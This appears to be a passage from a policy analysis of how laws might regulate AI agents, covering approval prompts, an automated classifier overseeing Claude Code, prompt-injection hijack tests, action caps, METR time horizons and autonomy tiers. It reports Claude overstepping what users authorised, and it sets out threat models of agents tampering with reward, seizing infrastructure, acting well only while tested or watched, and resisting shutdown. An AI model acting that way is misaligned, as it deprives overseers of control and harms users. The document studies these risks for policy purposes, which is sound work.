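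A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the proposed commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do reject some kinds of request.

Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that they were taking part in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

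The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, so professionals may reject more of the dangerous commands. Even so, the result counts against a law that relies on approval prompts. Reducing the number of prompts would help, but at the early-session rate users would still approve five out of six dangerous commands.

Many users had also turned off approval prompts. In mid-2026, 62% had used bypassPermissions mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands of a certain kind. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions. A rule that only required sellers to offer approval prompts would have changed nothing for these users. It would also have to forbid sellers from letting customers turn the prompts off.

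### Approval by another model

Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on the commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and it blocked 89% of those commands. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it had allowed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did when Manual mode was the default.

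The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flags. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user, or the run ends if nobody is present.

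Other coding tools have made similar changes. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain Cursor's version by arguing that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Claw Times, citing a post by OpenAI, reports that most use of the Codex desktop program inside the company now runs under Codex's own Auto-review setting.

The evidence for the classifier is weaker on realistic mistakes than on planted ones. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who had been reviewing every action carefully would probably be worse off with the classifier.

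Its comparison of real sessions is also hard to interpret. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Automated reviewers from different companies may also vary in quality. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack each agent through hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Most of the difference probably came from the models, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time even without auto mode's classifier. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. A law that accepted approval by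 software would need a performance standard, and regulators would have to repeat the tests whenever a company changed its model.

A legal test based on the user's role would also have to define the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent. If one agent starts a second and approves every step, the second is at L1 by their definition, even if no person is watching either agent. Claude Code's classifier did not make the request, so it isn't the user. Auto mode still fits L4 while a person is available to take over after repeated blocks. A legal test could avoid this problem by requiring a human user, but it would then favour the kind of approval that performed worse in Anthropic's experiment.

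Whether that is a mistake depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to prevent accidents, a classifier that catches more of them than a person does is the better approver. If it is meant to preserve human control over systems that may have undesirable goals, the classifier is a poor substitute for a person because it may share the agent's flaws. A person who approves almost everything isn't much of a safeguard either, but can be held responsible and can become more careful after a bad experience.

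### Interruption and review as oversight

Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants them to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the products that such a requirement would restrict, but the interruption data in its February study give the argument some support. In 32% of the interruptions it examined, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

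The agent can also ask the user for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. A product that behaves this way has some features of L3 even when it asks for no approvals. But this behaviour would be an unreliable basis for a legal classification, because the seller can train the agent not to do it or discourage it with an instruction, as auto mode does.

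A user can interrupt a run only while watching it. Someone at the keyboard can stop a 45-minute run that is going wrong, but not one that an incoming email triggers at 3 a.m. Even a user who is watching may not notice an irreversible action in time to stop it.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards doesn't require constant attention, and it suits programming because people can test the code in a pull request before they merge it. OpenAI also lets business customers export logs of Codex's approval decisions and network activity for later audits, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI's Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*. Auditors can use such logs to learn why an agent sent a confidential file to a stranger, but they can't undo the disclosure.

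People often skip this review too. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' pull requests, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of the merged requests it sampled from significant projects between mid-July and mid-August 2026, up from 44.3% in its sample from May and early June. In the earlier sample, people had reviewed 41.7% of Devin's merged requests in significant projects and 38.7% of Codex's. The samples are small, at 268 and 230 requests, and a programmer may read an agent's code without being recorded as its reviewer. But Devin's place at L4 depends heavily on the pull request as a checkpoint, and many customers seem to let its work through without a formal check.

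A law could require a named person to review an agent's work before it takes effect, and leave the steps in between to the agent. This would suit coding agents better than a prompt for every command, but it would do little for browser agents, whose actions take effect during the task. It would also be harder to enforce than a rule about prompts. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a product prompts the user before it buys something. The inspector would need the customer's records, and probably an interview with the reviewer, to establish that the reviewer had the time and knowledge to reject a 2,000-line change.

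## Test of planning horizon and time spent acting alone

Interrupting an agent or reviewing its work protects people only if they have the chance to do it. Cohen and colleagues worry that systems that plan well enough could prevent people from doing either, and want governments to stop anyone from building such systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement.

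### The ban on long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen explained the ban in September 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, a US policy group. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The definition doesn't mention danger, and Cohen thinks some systems that fit it would be "not only benign but magnificent". But he thinks nobody yet knows how to build those and avoid the dangerous ones.

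His central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. In an earlier paper, Cohen and two co-authors had argued that such an agent would probably seize control of human infrastructure if four assumptions held and a takeover was possible:

- It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
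- It can't rule out in advance that tampering with the process that delivers its reward would bring a high reward.
- Trying this out would not cost it very much.

Once the agent controlled its own reward, its main incentive would be to prevent interruptions. It could always reduce the risk of interruption further by using more energy, so it would never have a reason to stop. The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. Cohen notes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. A trained model might have a similar reluctance, though Cohen considers this much less likely for a system that selects its actions only for reward.

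Cohen thinks safety tests can't settle the matter because they depend on deceiving the agent. The tester puts the agent in a simulated world where escape seems possible and watches what it does. This works only if the agent mistakes the simulation for reality, since an agent that recognises the test has every reason to behave well until it is released. Cohen said that years of successful tests on weaker agents would provide no evidence about the first agent to recognise the test.

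The law Cohen described would contain the definition, list measurable stand-ins for capability, and prohibit development above that level of capability. One stand-in is the computing power used in training. Cohen gave no firm figure, but his guesses ranged from "10 to the 20 something" to "10 to the 30 something" operations. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, since even a perfect imitation pursues its goals no more competently than the person it copies. Cohen and colleagues also call for mandatory reporting and controls on production. Cohen accepted that the ban would catch some harmless systems and doubted that anyone could draw a very tight boundary, but he would relax the rules as the science improved.

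### Osogami's cap on consecutive actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, agrees with Cohen and colleagues about the danger but not about relying on training compute. Many recent agents owe much of their reasoning ability to computation they do after training. A cap on that computation would not work well either, because several people can run the same agent in parallel, and one run can reuse another's stored results. An agent that keeps learning can also learn to do in one quick step what once took a long search.

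He therefore proposes to count actions. If there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions carries a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever the state of the world at the start, then sequences of *T* actions are treated as acceptably low in risk. An agent may then take *T* consecutive actions on its own, after which it can consult a person and continue under careful supervision. When several agents work together, the regulator counts the actions in their combined "action graph", so splitting a job among ten agents doesn't multiply the allowance by ten.

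Developers would file three things with a regulator: the list of actions the agent may take, the cap and how they count toward it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami suggests counting calls to outside software and interactions with people, but not single tokens or internal reasoning. The choice of what to count can change the total considerably. In Anthropic's log of the scikit-learn repair, the run had 12 steps, but only about four if the count leaves out looking through files and submitting the work.

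Nobody could test every sequence. With 20 possible actions, there are about four quadrillion sequences of 12, so the evidence would always cover a small sample of them. If the cap rose by one action at a time and each increase took a week of evidence, going from 12 to 1,000 would take 19 years. Osogami intends the rule to slow the spread of autonomy, though a regulator would probably allow larger increases.

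A more serious weakness, which follows from the argument for the ban, is that an agent waiting for an opportunity to do harm would have a spotless record at *T* − 1 actions, and that record would then justify allowing it more actions. Osogami warns that agents may act harmlessly until a certain date or until their supervisors are inattentive. His cap limits how much such an agent can do before the next check, but the evidence for raising the cap is the kind Cohen distrusts.

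### Planning horizon, run length and time horizon

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. A planning horizon is how far ahead a system looks when it compares plans. Run length is how long one run lasts. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" to mean the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

A coding agent might take 40 minutes to repair a fault that would take an engineer three hours, picking each edit to get past the next error message. The task counts as three hours long in METR's terms, but the agent's planning horizon may be only a few minutes. A thermostat can run for years without planning anything, while a 20-minute run could produce a plan covering decades.

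METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a model's time horizon as the length of time it can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a time horizon of eight hours may never work for eight hours at a stretch.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. These people don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. METR then gives each model tools and a scaffold and runs it six times on every task.

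The next step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*],

where *t* is the human time for a task, *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. If *h* were five hours and *β* were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes. The 50% figure is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

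In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since accelerated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026.

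METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR's update also included a few tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. METR asked them to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of the results good enough.

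These numbers would be hard to use as legal thresholds. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it would have been unclear whether a statute banning models above eight hours applied to it. Much of the uncertainty comes from the longest tasks. In January 2026 the collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. By May, METR was calling any reading above 16 hours unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

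Two re-analyses help show which parts of the measurement are sound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

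The choice of tasks matters even more than the statistics. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on employees' real assignments was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The METR-based forecasts were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and METR says this about its own. A law has to specify one of these measures, and the choice could put the same model above or below an eight-hour line.

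### Whether training on hours-long tasks makes a model a long-term planner

In 2024, Cohen said that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, because companies train them on human feedback, but "just not very strong ones". Most of their ability came from imitating human text, and he called the combination "a kind of unholy hybrid". His exemption for pure imitators would not cover chatbots.

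The case for counting today's models as long-term planners is based on how they are rewarded in training. If a developer trains a model on programming tasks that last several hours and rewards it only if the finished program works, training favours early steps that help hours later, such as writing a careful test before changing anything. That is close to preferring one plan to another for its effect on a goal. Cohen described reinforcement learners with long horizons as the central case of long-term planners, and the definition doesn't require a model to write its plan down.

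The first argument against is that the reward stops when the task does. Cohen has himself designed an agent, called Boxed Myopic AI, that works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. It might be able to predict how its actions would affect the wider world, but those later effects wouldn't change its reward. If training works as intended, a model trained on three-hour tasks similarly pursues only the reward available within each task. Skill at long tasks also doesn't prove that a model plans ahead. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, and a model might manage that with a good memory and a sensible response to each problem as it appears.

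The comparison with Cohen's box is imperfect. His agent can't affect anything outside the room until the episode ends, whereas a coding agent may have a network connection throughout. Behaviour learned on three-hour tasks could also carry over to a month-long job. The wording of the definition supports including coding agents if "long" means hours, and excluding them if it means months or years. The purpose of the ban suggests months or years, because an agent has less reason to take over a power grid if its goals extend only a few hours ahead.

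Instead of using the vague adjective, a statute could specify the length of training tasks and the delay before the reward. Inspectors could find both in a developer's training records, which is easier than looking for plans inside a model. The developer might respond by dividing long tasks into short ones with separate rewards. Cohen would probably welcome that if it shortened the model's planning, but inspectors would have no valid test to confirm that it had.

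### Verdicts on the panel

The ban that Cohen and colleagues proposed would probably leave all ten products on sale. It applies only to systems capable of escaping human control, and there is no evidence that any product on the panel could take over human infrastructure. This conclusion is provisional because nobody has set the capability threshold the ban relies on, and Cohen and colleagues say tests can't show that a system above it is safe.

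The first column of verdicts in the table leaves out the capability threshold and takes "long" to mean a few hours. Its verdicts rest on the assumption that developers of agents for long assignments train the models on long tasks. The second column applies Osogami's cap and his condition that each permitted action be safe on its own in normal circumstances. He writes that an agent whose possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure this is "not yet fit for deployment". "Depends" means that a product would pass if the seller or customer restricted it to a list of safe actions and added a counter that stopped the run at the cap. A dash means that any entry would be a guess.

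| Product | Planning over hours, any capability | Cap on actions, with a list of safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot inline completion | Permitted | Permitted |
| Devin | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Claude Code | Prohibited | Depends |
| OpenAI Codex | Prohibited | Depends |
| ChatGPT agent | — | Prohibited |
| Perplexity Comet | — | Prohibited |
| ChatGPT deep research | Permitted in its launch version | Depends |
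| Kosmos | Prohibited | Depends |
| HubSpot Breeze agents | — | Depends |
| OpenAI Dots | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Settings do not change any verdict in the first column, because an approval prompt does not affect how far ahead a model plans. The test also fits models better than products. If OpenAI used one model for Codex, deep research and ordinary conversation, a ban on that model would remove all three, including the one that only answers questions.

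In the second column, the list of safe actions affects the results more than the cap does. A command line accepts any command, and a browser agent can press any button on any website, so neither has a list that a regulator could check. Claude Code and Codex can pass because their users can restrict them to certain commands or to a sandbox. Kosmos passes the safety condition for the same reason, but a low cap would make it impractical. It reads so many papers in a run that it would have to stop repeatedly for supervision unless the regulator didn't count reading.

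### Limits of 30 minutes, eight hours and seven days

Clock time is simpler to inspect than either planning or actions. Suppose a law limited how long an agent could act unattended, measured from a person's last instruction or decision until the agent stopped or a person made another decision. Approval by a classifier would not restart the clock. The table applies three possible limits to runs that companies have documented and to two longer undertakings.

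| Run | Length | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot suggestion | About a second | Within | Within | Within |
| Median Claude Code run | About 45 seconds | Within | Within | Within |
| Typical Codex cloud task, May 2025 | 1 to 30 minutes | Within | Within | Within |
| Deep research report, February 2025 | 5 to 30 minutes | Within | Within | Within |
| Longest 0.1% of Claude Code runs, early January 2026 | Over 45 minutes | Over | — | — |
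| GPT-5-Codex, company trial, September 2025 | Over 7 hours | Over | — | Within |
| Kosmos at full length | 12 hours | Over | Over | Within |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, company trial, November 2025 | Over 24 hours | Over | Over | Within |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, company trial, September 2025 | Over 30 hours | Over | Over | Within |
| Carlini's compiler project, as one undertaking | About two weeks | Over | Over | Over |
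| A Dot that watches an internet bill | Months | Over | Over | Over |

The 30-minute limit would not affect most everyday use, but it would interrupt more than one Claude Code run in 1,000, which is a lot for a popular product. An eight-hour limit would let users leave an agent unattended for a working day but would prohibit overnight jobs, including a full Kosmos run. The seven-day limit would apply only to the compiler project and the Dot, and only if the law treats linked runs as one.

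Counted separately, the compiler sessions average well under the eight-hour limit. Sixteen agents working without a break for two weeks would work a total of 5,376 hours, an average of at most about 2.7 hours for each of the nearly 2,000 sessions. The rule on linking sessions therefore matters more than the choice between eight hours and seven days.

### Why a fixed limit ages badly

Legislators who chose an eight-hour limit in 2024 would have had little reason to think it strict. Three of the ten products were on sale by the end of that year, and none of those three had a documented run longer than 30 minutes. By the end of 2025, Claude Code, Codex and Kosmos had all passed eight hours, at least in company trials or full-length runs. Ordinary use changed more slowly, but the longest Claude Code runs grew enough in a few months that a 30-minute limit would have gone from rarely noticeable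 to regularly inconvenient.

A limit on task difficulty would become outdated even faster. If lawmakers had set the limit at ten times the best model's time horizon, the best model would reach it after about 23 months at the older rate of doubling every seven months. At the current rate of doubling every 3.6 months, it would take 12 months. Over two years, the older rate multiplies the time horizon by about 11 and the current one by about 100.

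Meanwhile, agents do more within the same clock time. An agent that works four times as fast as a person can do two hours of human work in a 30-minute run. Sixteen such agents in parallel can do 32 hours of work before the limit expires, or 64 hours if the next model is twice as fast. They can only reach these totals if the work divides neatly among them. METR doesn't regard 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them side by side. Debugging a single complex system would gain much less from extra agents. But plenty of potentially harmful work can be divided, such as sending messages or searching many websites for the same security flaw.

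Clock time also depends on factors unrelated to risk. A contributor to *tdko's shortform*, a discussion thread about Anthropic's 30-hour claim, objected that anyone could make an old model work for 30 hours by slowing it down. Conversely, a company could bring a prohibited nine-hour run below eight hours by using faster chips, even though the agent would take exactly the same actions.

That manoeuvre does not work against Osogami's count, and the action graph covers parallel agents as long as they share a controller or report to one another. He has no solution for agents that happen to cooperate without communicating. As models improve, however, the same cap on actions allows more to happen before anyone checks. METR attributes much of agents' speed to their taking fewer actions than people, often writing in one go a program that a person would build up piece by piece. A single tool call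 can then run a script that changes 10,000 files.

Over time, more products therefore exceed a fixed time limit, while those that comply can do more damage within it. Regular revision would help, but no single number can fix both problems, because raising the limit to readmit long runs also gives fast agents more time to do damage. A regulator would do better to base the limit on what the agent can change, allowing days for a research system in a sandbox and minutes for one that can move money.

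## Test of autonomy, generality and intelligence combined

The Future of Life Institute and Aguirre propose rating a system as strong or weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The number of strong ratings would determine what its developer must prove before selling it. For example, a self-driving car acts alone but is weak in generality because it can only drive. A simple chatbot can discuss a wide range of subjects, but it waits for the user's next message, so it is weak in autonomy. Systems strong in all three would face the heaviest requirements because they could replace people outright.

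### How the tiers work

The Institute defines strong autonomy as the ability to do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Financial trading bots meet this definition, but GPT-4 does not. Strong generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the developer never trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. GPT-4 has strong generality, unlike image generators. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general.

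Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but is neither general nor autonomous, so the Institute puts it in tier 1. GPT-3 is in the same tier because it could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model new in early 2025, is in tier 2 because it was as broad as GPT-3 and could also answer science questions at PhD level.

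| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release (the Institute) | Before release (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration | Official approval of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level | A safety case to the same effect, plus independent audits |
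| RT-3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification that the system meets its specifications | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets listed specifications |
| RT-4 | Computing power above a cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Institute compares tier 2 with American nuclear power, where government-appointed experts must approve a study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million.

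Counting strong properties gives each one the same weight, which can understate a system's danger. A system that only answered questions about virology, at expert level, would have one strong property and fall in tier 1 with AlphaFold, though Aguirre says in a note that it should probably go higher. Counting can also overstate danger. Both documents list MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as strong in generality and intelligence. MuZero also plays long games without anyone supervising its moves, so on a literal reading it is strong in all three properties and belongs in the tier for AGI.

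### Safe harbours for weak, narrow and passive systems

Aguirre would back the tiers with liability. In the United States, an injured person normally has to show that somebody was at fault. Under his proposal, anyone who builds or operates a system that is strong in all three properties would pay for the harm it does, regardless of fault. Liability would be joint and several, so all the responsible companies would be liable and would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

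A safe harbour returns a developer to the ordinary fault-based rules. The developer can claim one by showing that a system is:

- weak, meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks;
- narrow, meaning that it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks for which the developer designed and trained it; or
- passive, meaning that it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.

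A provably safe system also qualifies. In each case, an agency or an accredited auditor must approve the developer's safety case.

These exemptions would sometimes remove joint liability where it would be most useful. If a Breeze agent broke the law, joint liability would hold both HubSpot and its customer responsible. But an agent that a customer builds for one marketing job is probably narrow, so the ordinary rules would apply and each company could still blame the other.

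### What a system can do and what it can easily be made to do

The Institute's definition of strong autonomy covers what a system "is able to perform". Aguirre's definition, published a month later, adds "or can easily be made to perform".

The extra words matter most for chat models. Suppose a company offers a model as capable as o3 only as a chatbot. The model answers and waits, so under the Institute's wording it has weak autonomy and belongs in tier 2. But a programmer with access to the model could add a scaffold without retraining it, so under Aguirre's wording it would have strong autonomy and belong in tier 3 even before anyone built the scaffold.

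How easily customers can add a scaffold depends on how the company sells the model. Customers who can download it, or call it from their own programs, can add one immediately. Customers with only a chat window would have to copy commands and results back and forth by hand. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that users of a widely available model will remove any removable guardrail.

He recognises that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In that case, tier 2 would contain hardly any advanced general-purpose models, because their generality and intelligence would bring autonomy too. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

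Yet both documents rate GPT-4 as weak in autonomy, even though programmers had been running it in loops since 2023. Presumably it worked too badly in those loops for them to count. If so, "perform" implies a reasonable success rate, and a regulator would have to set it.

The Institute's narrower wording already covered a product on sale. OpenAI released ChatGPT deep research a few days before the Institute published its standards, which cite the product's score on a very hard exam as evidence of rapid progress. Deep research ran on a version of o3 and searched without anyone approving its steps. The Institute didn't assign it a tier, but if o3 alone belongs in tier 2, o3 in a search loop seems to belong in tier 3.

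### Claude Code and the demand for proof

Claude Code has strong autonomy under either wording. In auto mode, a second model oversees it instead of a person. Most runs are short, but Claude Code can work for hours, and the definitions concern what a system can do.

Claude Code is also strong in intelligence by the Institute's standard, which o3 had met by February 2025. Anthropic's models have improved greatly since then. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Claude Code's models are general in the same sense as GPT-4, and the command line lets them do a wide range of tasks. Claude Code belongs in tier 3 because it is strong in all three properties.

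To sell it, Anthropic would need certificates from the national authorities of every country where people could use it. Under the Institute's scheme, these certificates depend on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification in every possible case, not just the cases tested. The proof would have to cover cybersecurity, robustness to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. It would also have to show that the system will never resist being turned off.

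Anthropic could perhaps prove something about the scaffold, for instance that it never calls the model again after the user presses "stop". Aguirre mentions such wrappers as a future target for proofs. In March 2025 he wrote that proofs were possible for "quite short programs and simple properties", and verification of ordinary software has advanced since then. But a command that Claude Code had already started might keep running on another machine after the scaffold stopped. Whether the model would try to avoid a shutdown depends on its trained weights, and nobody has proved such a property for a large language model.

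Robustness to malicious use is hard even to specify, because the same command can be legitimate or malicious. A programmer who asks Claude Code to search a server for security holes is doing maintenance if the server is their own, but may be committing a crime if it belongs to a stranger.

Although the Institute's scheme doesn't call tier 3 prohibited, Anthropic couldn't obtain the certificate today, so Claude Code would have to leave the market. The Institute hopes that AI will soon write verifiable programs to do the work of opaque neural networks. A company might one day sell a coding agent built that way, but it would be a different product from Claude Code.

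Aguirre's version of tier 3 is less absolute. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, describes a guarantee as the probability of an event, together with a reason to believe that figure. Anthropic could at least attempt this. If a regulator allowed one major harm per million runs, Anthropic would need about three million realistic test runs without a major harm to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Aguirre also requires "alignment with human values", which is not on the Institute's list and would be at least as hard to demonstrate.

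His definition of autonomy therefore puts more systems in tier 3, but his requirements give their developers a better chance of getting a licence.

Anthropic could instead try to move Claude Code down to tier 2 by weakening one property. Replacing its models with one at GPT-4's level would work, but few programmers would pay for it. Selling Claude Code with only Manual mode might work under the Institute's wording, if the regulator accepted that users who approve 97% of prompts provide "significant" oversight. It would probably fail under Aguirre's wording, because a customer could write a short script to answer "yes" to every prompt. Anthropic's only other option is to argue that a coding agent is narrow.

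### Whether a coding agent is narrow

Aguirre's glossary supports that argument. Its examples of Tool AI, his term for controllable systems that support people's work, include "advanced coding assistants" and "competent but narrow and controllable agents". He evidently didn't expect every coding product to need the strictest licence.

The comparison with driving suggests that coding agents are fairly general. A self-driving car can only steer, accelerate and brake, however capable its model, while a coding agent with a command line can do almost anything a computer can do. If a user asks Claude Code to estimate a tax bill from a folder of receipts, it can write a script that reads them and adds up the totals. It can also analyse an experiment or rearrange a photo collection. These tasks aren't part of a programmer's job, even though programmers are the intended customers. OpenAI has already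 blurred the commercial distinction between its coding agent, Codex, and its office agent by putting both in the same application.

A developer might reply that it trained the model specifically for programming. Cognition, for example, trained its SWE-2.1 coding model by applying reinforcement learning to an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. Aguirre suggests a similar approach, in which a developer spends half its computing budget on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks. He expects the result to combine superhuman skill in those tasks with general ability close to a human's. Such a model is specialised, but it hardly has a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks".

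Restricting the tools would be more convincing. A developer could allow a coding agent only to edit one project's files and run that project's automated checks. Running the checks also runs whatever code the agent has just written, so the developer would need a sandbox as well. The product might then qualify as narrow, though it could no longer install software or look up documentation on the web.

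### Verdicts on the panel

The table rates generality by what a customer can get the product to do, not by the breadth of the underlying model, because otherwise nearly every product would be general. It uses o3 as the threshold for strong intelligence. "Prohibited" means the product falls in tier 3 in every mode and would need a formal proof that its developer can't supply.

| Product | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier (the Institute's wording) | Verdict |
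|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot inline completion | Weak | Weak | Debatable | 0 or 1 | Permitted |
| Devin | Strong | Strong, through code | Probably strong | 3 | Prohibited |
| Claude Code | Strong, except in Manual mode | Strong, through code | Strong | 3, or 2 with only Manual mode | Depends on the mode |
| OpenAI Codex | Strong, except under close supervision | Strong, through code | Strong | 3, or 2 under close supervision | Depends on the mode |
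| ChatGPT agent | Strong between confirmations | Strong | Strong | 3 | Prohibited |
| Perplexity Comet | Strong | Strong | Probably strong | 3 | Prohibited |
| ChatGPT deep research | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 | Prohibited |
| Kosmos | Strong | Weak | Probably strong | 2 | Permitted |
| HubSpot Breeze agents | Strong without approvals | Weak | — | At most 2 | Permitted |
| OpenAI Dots | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 | Prohibited |

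Under Aguirre's wording, Claude Code and Codex would be in tier 3 in every mode, because customers can easily automate the approvals. The verdict would then depend on whether a regulator accepted the safety case.

OpenAI could hardly object to a high rating for intelligence, because it released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots at their launch, with the claim that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The rating for ChatGPT agent is more disputable, because a regulator who considered its checkout prompt and supervised emails significant oversight would put it in tier 2.

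Kosmos is in tier 2 because it accepts only a research objective and a dataset and always returns a report. A regulator could reasonably consider a system that works across the sciences general, which would put Kosmos in tier 3 too. Breeze agents do a few business jobs from templates, so they stay below tier 3 even when they run without approvals.

Oddly, deep research fails even though it changes nothing outside the conversation, while a Breeze agent that can edit customer records passes. Both documents count many-step tasks "and/or" complex actions as evidence of autonomy, so a long series of searches is enough to qualify. If the definition required both many steps and complex actions, deep research would drop to tier 2. Aguirre would probably welcome that change, since his glossary lists "AI-powered research tools" as Tool AI.

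### Compute caps as a substitute for a line between products

The top tier depends only on the two caps, 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it, and not on any of the three properties. Aguirre wants definitions for outright bans to be as crisp as possible, and computing power is easier to measure than generality. He concedes that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

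Aguirre's accounting rules close a loophole created by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one. The smaller model then performs much better than its own training compute would suggest, so Aguirre adds the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total. The total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and data preparation.

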